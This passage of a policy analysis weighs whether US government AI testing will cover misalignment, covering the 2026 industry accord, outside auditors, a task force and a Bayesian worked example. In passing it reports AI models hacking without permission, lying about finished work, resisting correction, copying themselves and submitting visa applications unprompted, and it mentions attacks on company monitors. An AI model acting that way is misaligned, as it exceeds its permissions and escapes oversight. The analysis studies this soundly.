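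The coverage may still be narrow. The companies are to monitor alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", the same three areas that the centre's mandate gives as examples of "demonstrable risks". The word "like" leaves room for other subjects, but a company could reasonably conclude that it must check whether a model hacks without permission and needn't check whether it lies to users about finishing their work.

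None of the four layers mentions loss of control, although webindia123 reports that the summit followed suggestions from technology executives to slow development or risk losing control. Monitoring for unintended hacking would detect one route to loss of control, but the layers do not specifically require companies to test whether a model would resist correction or copy itself elsewhere.

Trump's own remarks were about misuse. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes him as saying of people who don't use the models for good, "I believe we are going to nab them". He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies to do it.

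The Accord is weaker evidence about government testing, because it leaves the monitoring to companies and the checking to people they appoint. It has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it only "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A split is compatible with a White House that worries about misalignment but leaves the testing to industry.

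The auditors may not test for misalignment directly either. Their task is to assess whether a company's controls work, which they could do without measuring how often its models misbehave. Such audits could still be valuable. In July 2026, UK AISI described attacking leading AI companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses, and an American auditor could do the same.

Evaluators' independence is another problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest on evaluations by companies or by vendors they select. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, whereas under the Accord each company hires its own.

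### Three dates in the winter of 2026–27

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | What is due | What would favour continuity in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Companies form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls | A roadmap in which a US government body tests models for unprompted misbehaviour |
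| 31 January 2027 | Companies have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting | Standards that require such tests and give government testers a part in them |
| 22 February 2027 | Comments close on SP 2400-801, the centre's draft on measuring uplift | A companion draft on testing what models do unprompted |

Companies could meet both Accord deadlines under any of the three possibilities, because hiring an auditor isn't evidence of what the US centre tests. Missed deadlines would be evidence only about the companies' commitment. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so audit results are unlikely in the new year.

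The content of the roadmaps and standards will be more useful. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House described controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". If companies implement these controls by testing whether their models exceed their instructions, the US government will have encouraged misalignment testing. But this would count towards continuity in government testing only if a government body had a role in it.

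The end of the comment period is the weakest of the three tests, because NIST doesn't have to publish anything that day. Commenters can ask for propensity testing, but their requests would not show that the centre plans to do it. Whether a companion draft appears by the end of 2027 would be a fairer test.

### After the next agent incident

An incident gives both governments a reason to act, so their responses are easier to compare than their ordinary publications. The American baseline comes from the task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it.

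The task force's first "action" followed an Anthropic incident in which a model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October the task force had told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The 120-day deadline should fall by about mid-February, and a published plan could show whether the task force wants government tests as well as reports from companies.

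The British baseline is more demanding. Within two months of the July alert, the UK institute had built simulations of the same kind of attack and published rates for three OpenAI models. Continuity in both countries predicts that the US centre will do similar work within, say, six months of the next serious incident involving an American model. Narrowing and a split both predict that American officials will stop at reporting orders, containment advice and perhaps an investigation of the company.

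The narrowing reading predicts that, after another incident about as serious as July's, the British institute will repair its networks without explaining the model's behaviour. A minor incident would not test this, since the institute might respond the same way simply because staff were busy.

A change in the centre's budget would test the explanations for any American gap. If Congress gave the centre much more money without changing its task list, and misalignment results soon followed, understaffing was probably a bigger obstacle than the security framing. If the extra money went only to hacking and weapons tests, the mandate would look like the bigger obstacle.

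### How much should one American result change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why a published result would be much more informative than its absence. Suppose the question is whether the US centre will publish a misalignment result for a named American model by the end of 2027. The calculation below uses illustrative guesses for the starting beliefs and the chances of running a test.

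| Illustrative figures | Narrowing in both | Continuity in both | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief beforehand | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that the centre runs such a test | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that it publishes a test it has run | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Chance of a published result | 1.25% | 10% | 1.25% |
| Belief after a published result | 3% | 77% | 19% |
| Belief after no published result | 10% | 28% | 62% |

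The record gives some basis for estimating the chance that an evaluation will be published. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations and published five, or about one in eight.

To update on a published result, we multiply the starting probability of each reading by the chance of seeing that result if that reading is true. This gives 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 for continuity, 0.10 × 0.0125 = 0.00125 for narrowing, and 0.60 × 0.0125 = 0.0075 for a split. The three products add up to 0.03875, so one published test would raise the probability of continuity from 30% to 0.03 / 0.03875, or about 77%, making it the most likely reading.

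If the centre publishes no result, the prior probability of each reading is multiplied by the chance of seeing no result under that reading. Continuity then gets 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 out of a total of 0.96125, or about 28%. This is only two percentage points lower than before, because the centre would probably publish nothing even if it did run the test.

If the chance of publication is the same in all three cases, it does not affect how far a published result should shift belief. A published result is eight times as likely under continuity as under either alternative, because the centre is eight times as likely to run the test. But the chance of publication strongly affects how far silence should shift belief. If the centre published 90% of its tests, silence would cut belief in continuity from 30% to about 12%.

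These answers depend on the guesses used. Someone who gives the centre a 40% chance of running an occasional misalignment test even in a split or under narrowing should move only from 30% to about 46% after a published result. The centre has also published no full assessment of an American model since it was renamed in 2025, so its publication rate for those models is probably below one in eight, which would make the absence of a published result even weaker evidence.

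The calculation also can't be repeated for each month without published tests of American models as if the months were independent evidence. A single decision to keep those tests confidential could explain years without publication.
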